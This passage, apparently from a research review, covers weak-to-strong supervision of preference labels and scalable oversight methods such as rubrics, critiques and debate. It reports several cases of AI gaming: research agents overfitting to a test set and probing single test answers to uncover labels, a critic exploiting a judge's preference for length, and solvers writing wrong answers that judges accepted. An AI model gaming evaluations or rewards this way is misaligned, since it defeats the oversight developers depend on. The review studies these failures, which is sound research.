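The method also did badly when the student wrote new pairs during training and the small model labelled them. On the combined data, a 3-billion-parameter student reached only 55.1% this way. It reached 85.3% when an off-the-shelf reward model labelled the pairs instead. That model was about the same size as the small model, so a lack of parameters can't explain the difference. The team attributes it to the student's new answers, which were unlike the fixed dataset that the small model had learned from.

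### Weak models in place of human labellers

CW-DPO builds on *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024), which also used a labeller with 125 million parameters but gave all its labels equal weight. Tao and Li trained students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When scored by a large reward model, students trained on weak labels did about as well as students trained on human labels, and sometimes better. With GPT-4 as the judge on 100 prompts, each kind of student won about half the time.

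The labeller's size made little difference. Labellers with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters produced students that performed almost equally well. GPT-4, which labelled pairs from written instructions without training on the human comparisons, sometimes did worse than the smallest labeller. Afzali and colleagues found that size had a similarly small effect on the labels themselves, with a Qwen labeller's average agreement with human labels rising from 62.5% at 0.5 billion parameters to 65.7% at 7 billion.

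One reason may be that the human labels set a low standard. The 125-million-parameter labeller in Tao and Li's study agreed with the human labels on 60.6% of pairs. When Bai and colleagues first collected this data, a crowdworker and a researcher agreed only about 63% of the time.

Tao and Li also trained one student on only the weak labels that matched the human labels and another on only those that contradicted them.

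| Weak labels used for training | Agreement with human labels | Average score of the student's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained student) | – | 2.2 |
| All | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Only those that match | 100% | 4.78 |
| Only those that contradict | 0% | 4.01 |

Labels that always contradicted the human choice still produced about two-thirds of the gain. Tao and Li point out that these labels were mostly on close pairs, and the large reward model agreed with the weak labeller on 44.3% of them. This explains why such labels do little harm, but not why they help so much, since the reward model gave a slightly higher average score to the answers the weak labeller had marked as worse.

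A likelier cause is the step before DPO, in which each student learned to imitate the answers labelled as better. Imitating almost any sensible answer makes a model that only continues text a better assistant, whichever of the two answers is labelled as better. Most of the measured gain is therefore weak evidence of the labels' quality.

The CW-DPO experiments avoid this problem by comparing the policy with the student after the imitation step. But students with different labels imitated different answers in that step. If the paper compared each policy with its own starting model, a student that started out worse could more easily show a large improvement. In a direct comparison of 7-billion-parameter students, the reward model scored the CW-DPO student's answer higher than the human-label student's answer more than half the time on each of four datasets, so CW-DPO's advantage is probably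 not just a result of how improvement was measured.

### Learning from the difference between two weak models

Preference training can also use answers that are all worse than what the student can already write. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the difference in quality between two weak answers, the delta, can be enough to improve a student.

They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in an answer, which is easy to count. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer.

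| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate the examples lowered its output towards their level. Preference training taught it that more headings were better, and it came to use far more than any example it had seen, eventually turning nearly every word into a heading. The same experiment is therefore also a clear case of over-optimisation.

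Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to the Tülu 3 training recipe, which uses answers from several strong models and has GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. They started from the same 8-billion-parameter student and the same prompts, but took one answer to each prompt from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and one from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They always labelled the larger model's answer as better, without having a judge read either answer.

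| Model | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.8 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57.5 |
| Student before preference training | 57.2 |
| Student trained on the Qwen pairs | 63.4 |
| Student trained on the Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The student improved by 6 points, although the better of the two Qwen models was only about as good as the student. Even pairs from the 1.5-billion-parameter and 0.5-billion-parameter models, both much weaker than the student, raised its average to 59.3.

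Labels based on model size agreed with GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of the pairs. When GPT-4o relabelled the same answers, the student scored 62.9, slightly less than with the size-based labels. Size-based labels are easy to produce and still fairly accurate because the developer already knows which model is better overall. A weak supervisor judging two answers from the same model lacks that information.

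Increasing the delta helped until it reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point quality scale, and then the benefit levelled off. Even with a positive delta, training the student to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to answers from the 32-billion or 14-billion version made it worse. The probabilities it assigned to both answers fell during training. The team suspects that the student was learning to avoid answers much better than its own.

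A mathematical model shows why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its quality is the cosine of its angle to the ideal direction, so a perfect model scores 1. Suppose the student scores 0.8, the better teacher 0.3 and the worse teacher 0.1. A student that fully imitated the better teacher would end up at 0.3. Preference training instead moves the student along the difference between the teachers, which points partly towards the ideal because 0.3 is greater than 0.1. The size of this useful signal is

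(0.3 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.072

It shrinks as the student improves, to about 0.02 for a student at 0.95. The difference between the teachers also contains errors, which are most harmful when they align with the student's own. Geng and colleagues prove that such alignment is rare in a space with enough dimensions, so most pairs of teachers improve the student if training stops in time. Real language models are trained on similar text, so their errors may align more often than the theorem assumes.

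### Transferring the effect of alignment

Weak-to-strong preference optimisation, a 2025 method by Zhu and colleagues, compares a single small model before and after alignment. Afzali and colleagues describe the method as transferring the small model's alignment behaviour to a stronger model.

DPO's implicit score shows how such a transfer can work. It compares an answer's probability before and after training, so the small model's two versions provide a score for any answer, including answers from the large model. If the large model trains on that score with the usual KL penalty, its best policy is

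π_strong(y|x) ∝ π_strong,ref(y|x) · (π_weak(y|x) / π_weak,ref(y|x))^k

The models marked "ref" are the versions before alignment, and k sets the strength of the transfer. Suppose alignment raised the small model's probability of giving a polite answer from 2% to 6%. With k = 1, the large model's probability of giving that answer triples relative to answers whose probability in the small model didn't change.

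The large model learns only how alignment changed the small model. If the small model gives a sophisticated answer the same low probability before and after alignment, the ratio is 1, and the large model isn't penalised for giving that answer. But if alignment mainly taught the small model to write longer answers, the large model will learn that too. A related method, weak-to-strong search, uses the same ratio to guide the large model as it generates text, without training it.

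### Why these results are hard to compare with PGR

A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 10% and a claim to match human labels can both be true, because they measure different things.

| Study | What it measures | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | A reward model's accuracy on human comparisons | The student moves from the supervisor's accuracy towards the ceiling |
| Tao and Li | Quality of a policy's answers, according to a reward model and GPT-4 | The policy matches one trained on human labels |
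| Afzali and colleagues | How often the policy's answers beat those of its starting model | The policy beats one trained on human labels |
| Geng and colleagues | Average on 11 benchmarks | The policy matches one trained on GPT-4o's labels |

Tao and Li say their findings challenge the large gap that Burns and colleagues reported between weak and human labels. They argue that accuracy on human comparisons is a questionable measure because the comparisons are noisy, but random noise doesn't lower PGR on average. A better argument for their approach is that a 1-point difference in a reward model's accuracy may hardly affect the policy. Weak labels could then be good enough even though the student learns little beyond them.

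Converting the other results into a PGR can also mislead. If the 3-billion Qwen model counted as the supervisor in the delta learning experiment and the Tülu 3 data as the ceiling, PGR would be

(63.4 − 57.5) / (63.0 − 57.5) = 107%

But the student was already about as good as the supervisor before this training, and the supposed ceiling came from another model's labels instead of correct ones.

### Anthropic's automated search for better methods

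In April 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic reported much larger gains on PGR itself in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an older model with half a billion parameters, to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base in choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test set also included pairs from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so part of it was unlike the training data.

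Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, drawing out the strong model's own judgements without labels, and critic training, in which the student writes critiques to help the supervisor. The best PGR they achieved was 0.23.

The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and posted its findings where the others could read them. The best PGR was 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined agent time, at a cost of about $18,000. Agents given different research directions at the start did better than agents given none, which soon converged on a few ideas such as self-training.

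The published case studies leave out the method that reached 0.97, but they describe five others.

| Method | How it works | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Finds a pattern in the strong model's hidden states that may separate better from worse answers, favours pairs where it agrees with the weak label, then tunes the student to give confident verdicts that don't depend on the order of the answers | 0.93 |
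| EM posterior | Corrects each weak label using the strong model's own judgement | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the pairs whose weak labels best fit the strong model's representations | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains on the more confident half of the labels first, then on all of them at a lower learning rate | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels of pairs that the student finds hard to learn | 0.62 |

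Several of these methods resemble older ones. The MDL curriculum uses the supervisor's confidence, as does the older method of training on only the confident labels. That method reached at most 0.23 when the researchers tuned it. The curriculum may do better because it eventually uses all the data, or because the agents could try more variations.

Overlap density favours pairs whose weak label is easy to predict from the strong model's representations and matches the labels of similar pairs. Correct labels should often meet both conditions, but so should the labels of a supervisor that always prefers longer answers.

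### How the EM posterior method works

Expectation–maximisation (EM) is a standard way to estimate a hidden quantity by alternating between guessing it and refitting a model. Here the hidden quantity is the correct label for each pair. The method doesn't use any labels known to be correct.

1. The strong base model chooses between answers A and B without any training. It does this with several prompt wordings and with the answers in both orders, for example three wordings and two orders. The differences between its log-probabilities for A and B give a first estimate, called the prior, of how likely A is to be better.
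2. For each pair, the method records how confident the weak supervisor was, which answer the strong model favoured on average and by how much, how much its choice varied between wordings, and whether the two models agreed.
3. From these features, the method estimates how often the weak supervisor is right on each kind of pair. It chooses the estimates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
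4. Bayes' rule combines the weak label with the prior to give a corrected probability, the posterior. The method then sharpens this probability where it is confident and softens it where it is not.
5. The student trains on the corrected probabilities as soft labels. Its predictions then help to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability and correct the labels again. The method runs this cycle twice.

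Suppose the strong model gives a 70% chance that A is better, but the weak label is B. The corrected probability depends on how reliable the supervisor is on pairs of that kind:

| Estimated accuracy of the weak supervisor | Corrected probability that A is better |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.61 |
| 80% | 0.37 |
| 95% | 0.11 |

If the supervisor does no better than chance, the method discards the supervisor's label and keeps the strong model's estimate. If the supervisor is usually right, its label overrides that estimate. Unlike ordinary confidence weighting, which can only reduce the influence of a doubtful label, this method can reverse the label.

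The third step is the weak one, because without correct labels the method has to estimate the supervisor's reliability partly from its agreement with the strong model. If both models prefer longer answers, they will agree on many wrong labels, and the method will treat those labels as reliable. The strong model's judgement also has to be good. The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues tested in 2023 relies on that judgement too, and it didn't help with reward modelling.

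### How much of the 0.97 is real

The agents could submit predictions for the test set as often as they liked and received a PGR each time, so some of the improvement may come from choosing methods that happened to do well on that test. If 100 methods were equally good and each measured PGR had a standard error of 0.05, the highest-scoring one would appear about 0.13 better than it was. That effect is too small to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

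Wen and colleagues found that some agents trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the one with the highest test score, and used it to train the next model. Others changed their answer on one test pair at a time and watched whether PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, and limiting submissions suppressed them only when the limit was very low, about 10 over hundreds of hours.

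Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative. The team applied two of the agents' methods to maths and coding, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct, and allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method worked on both tasks, but the other worked only on maths. It failed on coding, where the strong model's untrained judgements were much weaker. So at least part of the improvement carried over, but the team tested only two methods, on the same pair of models.

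The production trial mentioned earlier was less encouraging. The researchers applied the EM posterior method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and comparisons of how helpful chatbot answers were. The best version gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which is within noise. This result and the failure on coding suggest that a method that depends on the strong model's initial judgement works only where developers can get a good initial judgement from it.

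The comparison with the two researchers is also limited because they tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The researchers' results show that the known methods left much of the gap unrecovered on this dataset, but we don't know how well people would have done with the same freedom and number of attempts.

In this study, human preferences were about as hard to learn from weak labels as maths and coding. Most of the ordinary baselines had a PGR of around 0.2 on all three. Maths and coding solutions are either right or wrong, so disagreement between human labellers can't explain the low PGR on those tasks. The 2023 language benchmarks may have been unusually easy, rather than preferences being unusually hard, but one pair of small models isn't enough evidence to tell.

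### Whether the gains carry over to other preferences

A reward model needs to work on requests unlike those it was trained on. In May 2026, Le and colleagues tested this with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each student on weak labels from one dataset, then tested it on that dataset and on the other two of the same kind. The datasets differ in several ways at once. For example, HelpSteer3's prompts are on average more than three times as long as Anthropic's, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 instead of people.

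The table shows Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3. For each column, the last row shows an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the reference labels of the dataset it was tested on.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor, 1 billion parameters | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| Student, 8 billion, plain training | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
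| 8 billion, reference labels from HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
| 8 billion, reference labels from the tested dataset | 79.3% | 77.3% | 72.6% |

The student improved on its supervisor on all three datasets, but on Anthropic Helpful it was still close to guessing. Weak labels were only part of the reason, since a model trained on HelpSteer3's reference labels reached 61.0% there. Across all transfers in the study, students with plain training averaged 6.4 points below a model trained on the target dataset. About 5.2 of those points remained when the training labels were correct, and the weak labels accounted for the other 1.2.

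Results on the source dataset were uneven. With plain training, the Llama students beat their supervisors by between 1.0 and 4.9 points on all six datasets. The Qwen students ranged from 3.1 points below their supervisors to 1.5 points above. Some PGR values were absurd, including one of 2,700%, because the supervisor's accuracy was close to the ceiling.

Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels replaces generally useful representations in the strong model with features specific to one dataset. Their method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty for this to the usual loss:

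loss = preference loss + λ · D

D is the average squared difference between the student's final hidden states and those of a frozen copy of the original model, computed over each answer's tokens and summed over the two answers. The penalty works like the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, but it limits changes inside the network rather than in its output. The best setting was λ = 0.0001, the weakest of the three tested. The penalty added about 14% to training time.

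In the HelpSteer3 example, ANCHOR raised the student's accuracy to 77.6% on HelpSteer3, 71.8% on UltraFeedback and 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful, where the student did as well as the model trained on HelpSteer3's reference labels. Across all transfers, ANCHOR reduced the average shortfall due to weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2. The confidence loss hardly changed that shortfall, and SEAM, a method in which the strong model helps with the labelling, increased it.

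ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of the study's 60 comparisons against three other methods. This count overstates its lead because it includes each transfer to another dataset twice, once as a plain gain over the supervisor and once after subtracting any loss on the source dataset, and the two figures are often identical. In a separate count, ANCHOR came closest to a model trained on the target dataset in 11 of 24 transfers, more than any other method.

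Llama reward models trained with ANCHOR also picked the best of four UltraFeedback answers more often than those given plain training, by 2.2 percentage points on average. Le and colleagues did not use the models' scores to train a policy.

Keeping the student close to the original model did not overcome every difference between datasets. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its supervisor's 59.4%. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3's human preference labels scored only 58.4%, so better labels from that dataset would not have been enough to match the supervisor either.

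## Ways to help a weak judge label better

Weighting, filtering and anchoring all start from labels the weak supervisor has already produced. Developers can also try to improve the labels themselves by changing how the judge works or what it reads before deciding.

| Method | What the judge receives | What it must still decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the verdict | Only the prompt and the answers | Everything |
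| Rubric | A list of questions about each answer | The reply to each question |
| Critique | Possible faults, usually found by a stronger model | Whether each fault is real, and how much it matters |
| Debate | Arguments from two models on opposite sides | Which side is right |

### Judges that reason first

A judge that writes out its reasoning can check the answers it is judging. In the coat example, it can take 20% off £96 and find that the result isn't £80. The two most accurate judges on JudgeBench reasoned at length before answering. Reasoning helps most when the text given to the judge contains everything it needs. It can't supply a fact the judge never learned, such as the year of a minor treaty.

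Some generative reward models learn in training to work out what a good answer looks like before they compare the candidates. RM-R1, for example, writes its own criteria for an open-ended prompt and solves a maths or coding problem itself. Its training rewards verdicts that match known labels, so the method needs labels that are already good.

Extra reasoning doesn't always make a better judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether an answer is correct. Phi-4 did best, with 89.55% accuracy, ahead of Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, a version trained to reason at length. In the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, reasoning judges were more accurate than verdict-only judges, but policies trained with reasoning judges mostly reached lower peak ratings.

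### Splitting the judgement with a rubric

A rubric replaces "which answer is better?" with several smaller questions. Suppose a user writes, "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for a sore back?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding.

Answer A says that a standard dose of ibuprofen with food is fine for a few days, even with warfarin. It adds advice on stretching, heat, and when to see a doctor about back pain. Answer B says in two sentences that the user should avoid ibuprofen because of the bleeding risk and ask a pharmacist about paracetamol.

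| Question | Answer A | Answer B | Needs medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it give a clear yes or no? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it mention the warfarin? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it suggest another way to relieve the pain? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it say when to see a doctor about the back? | Yes | No | No |
| Is its advice on combining the two drugs correct? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it warn of the main danger? | No | Yes | Yes |

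If every question is marked correctly, B wins by 5 points to 4. A judge with no medical knowledge can mark the first four questions but has to guess at the last two. If it awards both answers the points for those two, A wins by 6 to 5. The rubric shows which questions require medical knowledge, but the judge still lacks the knowledge to mark them.

A pharmacist could rewrite the last question as "Does it warn that ibuprofen and warfarin together raise the risk of bleeding?" Anyone who can read could then answer it, because the person who wrote the rubric has supplied the expertise. Human reference answers helped judges in the same way in the tests by Krumdick and colleagues. A mistaken rubric would presumably do as much harm as a mistaken reference answer.

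Questions this specific suit only one prompt, so somebody has to write new ones for each prompt. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that attempts to fix the problems with machine labels often bring back human experts to design rubrics. A developer can have a strong model write the rubrics instead, but then the judge depends on that model being right.

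The weight given to each item matters too. B won by only one point, even though A's advice could put the user in hospital. A developer could make correctness a condition, so that an answer with dangerous advice loses regardless of what else it contains. Otherwise the policy can collect points for easy items, for instance by including a line in every answer about when to see a doctor.

### Critiques from a stronger model

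A critique points the judge to a specific fault. Elasky and colleagues trace the idea to Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), who found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in model-written code. The critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but were better at writing critiques.

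Real and imaginary faults affect weak and strong judges differently. Take the earlier weak judge, which finds 20% of errors and otherwise picks the longer answer 70% of the time. When the longer answer is wrong, it is right on 44% of pairs. Suppose a critic points out 80% of the errors the judge missed, and the judge can confirm 90% of those once it knows where to look. Its accuracy on these pairs rises to

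0.776 + 0.224 × 0.3 = 84%

where 0.776 is the new share of errors found. The same critic raises the strong judge, which finds 90% of errors unaided, from 93% to 98%. Now suppose the critic also raises false objections that overturn some correct verdicts. They would have to overturn nearly half of the weak judge's correct verdicts to cancel its gain, but only about 5% of the strong judge's.

Elasky and colleagues tested critiques on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles with known solutions. A strong model proposed a solution, then acted as critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the solution and giving reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

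The team scored the judges by macro-F1, which weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Proposer and critic → judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without → with critic |
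|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (within noise) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (within noise) | 67% → 53% |

The range in the first row comes from two versions of the judge's instructions. In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted a smaller share of wrong solutions, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected correct solutions about as often as before. For a reward model, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it.

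In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Both problems occurred in both pairings, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Like the critics in the successful pairings, these critics were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage alone isn't enough to help the judge.

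The critic's first message produced the whole gain. Letting both sides reply to each other left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent adviser didn't close the gap, which suggests the judge benefited from the criticism and not simply from more text.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In a full debate, two models argue for opposite answers. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 to supervise systems that know more than their judges. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws.

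Many studies compare debate with an adviser who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), both people and language models judge less accurately with such an adviser than with a debate, and many of the human errors arise because the adviser obscures the relevant evidence. This comparison is an easy test for debate, since a judge who ignored the adviser might also do better.

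*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) added a comparison between debate and letting the judge answer alone. On closed tasks, where no text is hidden from the judge, debate again beat the single adviser. But for the two weaker judges, Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5, debate was little or no better than answering alone.

Elasky and colleagues note that debate looks more effective when the debaters can read a passage that the judge can't. Some of that gain probably comes from the debaters quoting the passage, which gives the judge new evidence rather than helping it assess evidence it already has.

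*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used people and language models to judge debates about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a claim before and after reading the debate.

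| Task | Judge | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on a passage the judge can't see | People and language models | More accurate than with one adviser |
| Closed tasks | Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 | Little or no better than answering alone |
| Little-known science and technology | People | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Little-known science and technology | GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% |
| Little-known science and technology | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% (not quite significant) |

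Debate raised the human judges' accuracy by 16 points, while a single adviser left it about where it had started. The judges began below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the general topic. After the debate they were only 8 points above guessing. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, with accuracy rising from 50.6% to 58.4%, but its statistical test (p = 1.0) doesn't support this.

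Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting did not significantly help the language models, likely because they tend to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* found that the best small judges shared most of their mistakes, and that the best jury of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points. When small judges debated each other, every group did worse than its strongest member alone.

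Two advisers can also work together, as in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), where they settle their differences step by step and give the judge the result. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, this did better than debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge, but worse by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. The paper suggests that weak judges find it easier to check an agreed solution than to decide between two sophisticated arguments. However, the judge gets no warning when both advisers make the same mistake.

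### Help that misleads the judge

A model that can explain a real error to a weak judge can probably also convince the judge of one that doesn't exist. This is the main objection to all assistance from stronger models. It becomes more serious when developers reward the assistant for winning, because training then favours whatever persuades the judge.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much rhetoric alone can sway people's judgments. They generated debates about detective stories with known culprits, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to make them longer, add jargon, include logical fallacies, or fix the reader's attention on an early claim. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

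The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong, by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If 60% of people normally identified the culprit, about 69% would do so when the rewritten side was telling the truth and about 51% when it wasn't. The estimates for the four techniques were similar, but none was statistically significant by itself. The longer versions also contained an extra supporting reason, so their effect wasn't purely stylistic.

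The researchers used only rewritten debates that had shifted the verdict of at least one of six language models, so the result overstates the effect of an ordinary difference in style. It may still approximate the effect in training, because a debater trained to win also searches for whatever sways the judge.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed such a search directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve maths problems and criticise its own solutions, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In early runs, which had no limit on critique length, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long texts.

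A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, and with it the experiment became the best evidence against the objection. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes that called the solution correct, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The known answers served only to measure the results.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on unseen problems |
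|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. This differs from PGR elsewhere because the starting point is a policy trained with the unaided judge rather than the weak supervisor itself.

The gain of 2 points is small, but the two runs differed more as training went on. With the judge alone, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate run, which added a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its peak accuracy. This stability is valuable to a developer without an answer key, who can't tell when to stop training. But the debate run also used a quarter of the learning rate and spent half of each batch on the critic, so slower learning may explain part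 of its stability.

When the team made the judge even weaker, the solver exploited it sooner, but an extra round of debate offset this. Debate also raised accuracy when the model had instructions to behave badly.

Other results are less encouraging. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, also on maths, in which the solver improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. That study used easier problems, most of which its model could already solve, and limited how long the model could reason, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Carro and colleagues found that in groups of similar judges, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In more varied groups, the opposite happened.

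The risk seems to depend heavily on how developers train the assistant. The critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues were not trained against the judge, and they mostly erred by failing to object to wrong solutions, rarely by inventing faults. The DeepMind critic that exploited length had learned from the judge's votes. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains critics to tell good answers from bad ones as well as to give helpful feedback, which should discourage empty objections.

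Making judges harder to persuade also has a drawback, since they may then reject true objections as well as false ones. When Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic to convince the judge, the critic learned slowly, perhaps because the judge's decisions were too noisy and too hard to change.

### Results on preference labels

Code, puzzles and maths have right answers, so a critic can point to a failed test or a wrong step. With preferences, a critic's strongest objection may be that an answer is too long. Two studies from 2026 tested assistance on preference labels directly.

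Critic training uses reinforcement learning to teach the strong student to write critiques that help the weak teacher label pairs. In the April study by Wen and colleagues, researchers tuned this and other existing methods by hand, and none recovered more than 23% of the performance gap on chat preferences (a PGR of 0.23).

Critic training did no better on coding. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a PGR of 0.47 for the best automated method and calls this double the human-tuned baseline, so critic training can't have recovered much more than 0.23. The student had only 4 billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues say that approaches using reinforcement learning mostly failed on models this small but might work on more capable ones.

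In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the strong model writes several answers to a prompt, and the weak model comments on each instead of labelling them. A frozen copy of the strong model reads the comment and acts as the teacher. Training moves the strong model, which doesn't see the comment, towards the teacher's behaviour. The comments must not mislead, because the strong model would learn from a bad comment in the same way as from a good one.

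In SEAM, the strong model writes principles for judging the pair, then reasoning based on them, but the weak model still chooses the label. Le and colleagues tested it in their May study of transfer between preference datasets. With Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, the SEAM student beat the weak teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful and 6.25 on UltraFeedback, but fell 15.67 points below it on HelpSteer3 itself.

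The student scored about 63% on Anthropic Helpful, slightly above the 61.0% of a model trained on HelpSteer3's reference labels. On HelpSteer3 it scored only 58%, compared with the teacher's 74%. One possible explanation is that the strong model's principles described helpfulness in general, while HelpSteer3's labellers followed that project's own guidelines. The study measured the accuracy of the students but not of the labels, so it can't show whether the strong model's reasons misled the weak one.

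The gains on unfamiliar data were also unreliable. A Llama student trained with SEAM on UltraFeedback scored 6.65 points below its teacher on UltraFeedback and 5.68 points below it on HelpSteer3. A Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, beat its teacher on that dataset but scored 8.49 points below it on Anthropic Harmless. Averaged over all transfers to other datasets, SEAM students were 8.05 points less accurate than models trained on the target dataset's own labels, compared with 6.37 points for students with plain training.
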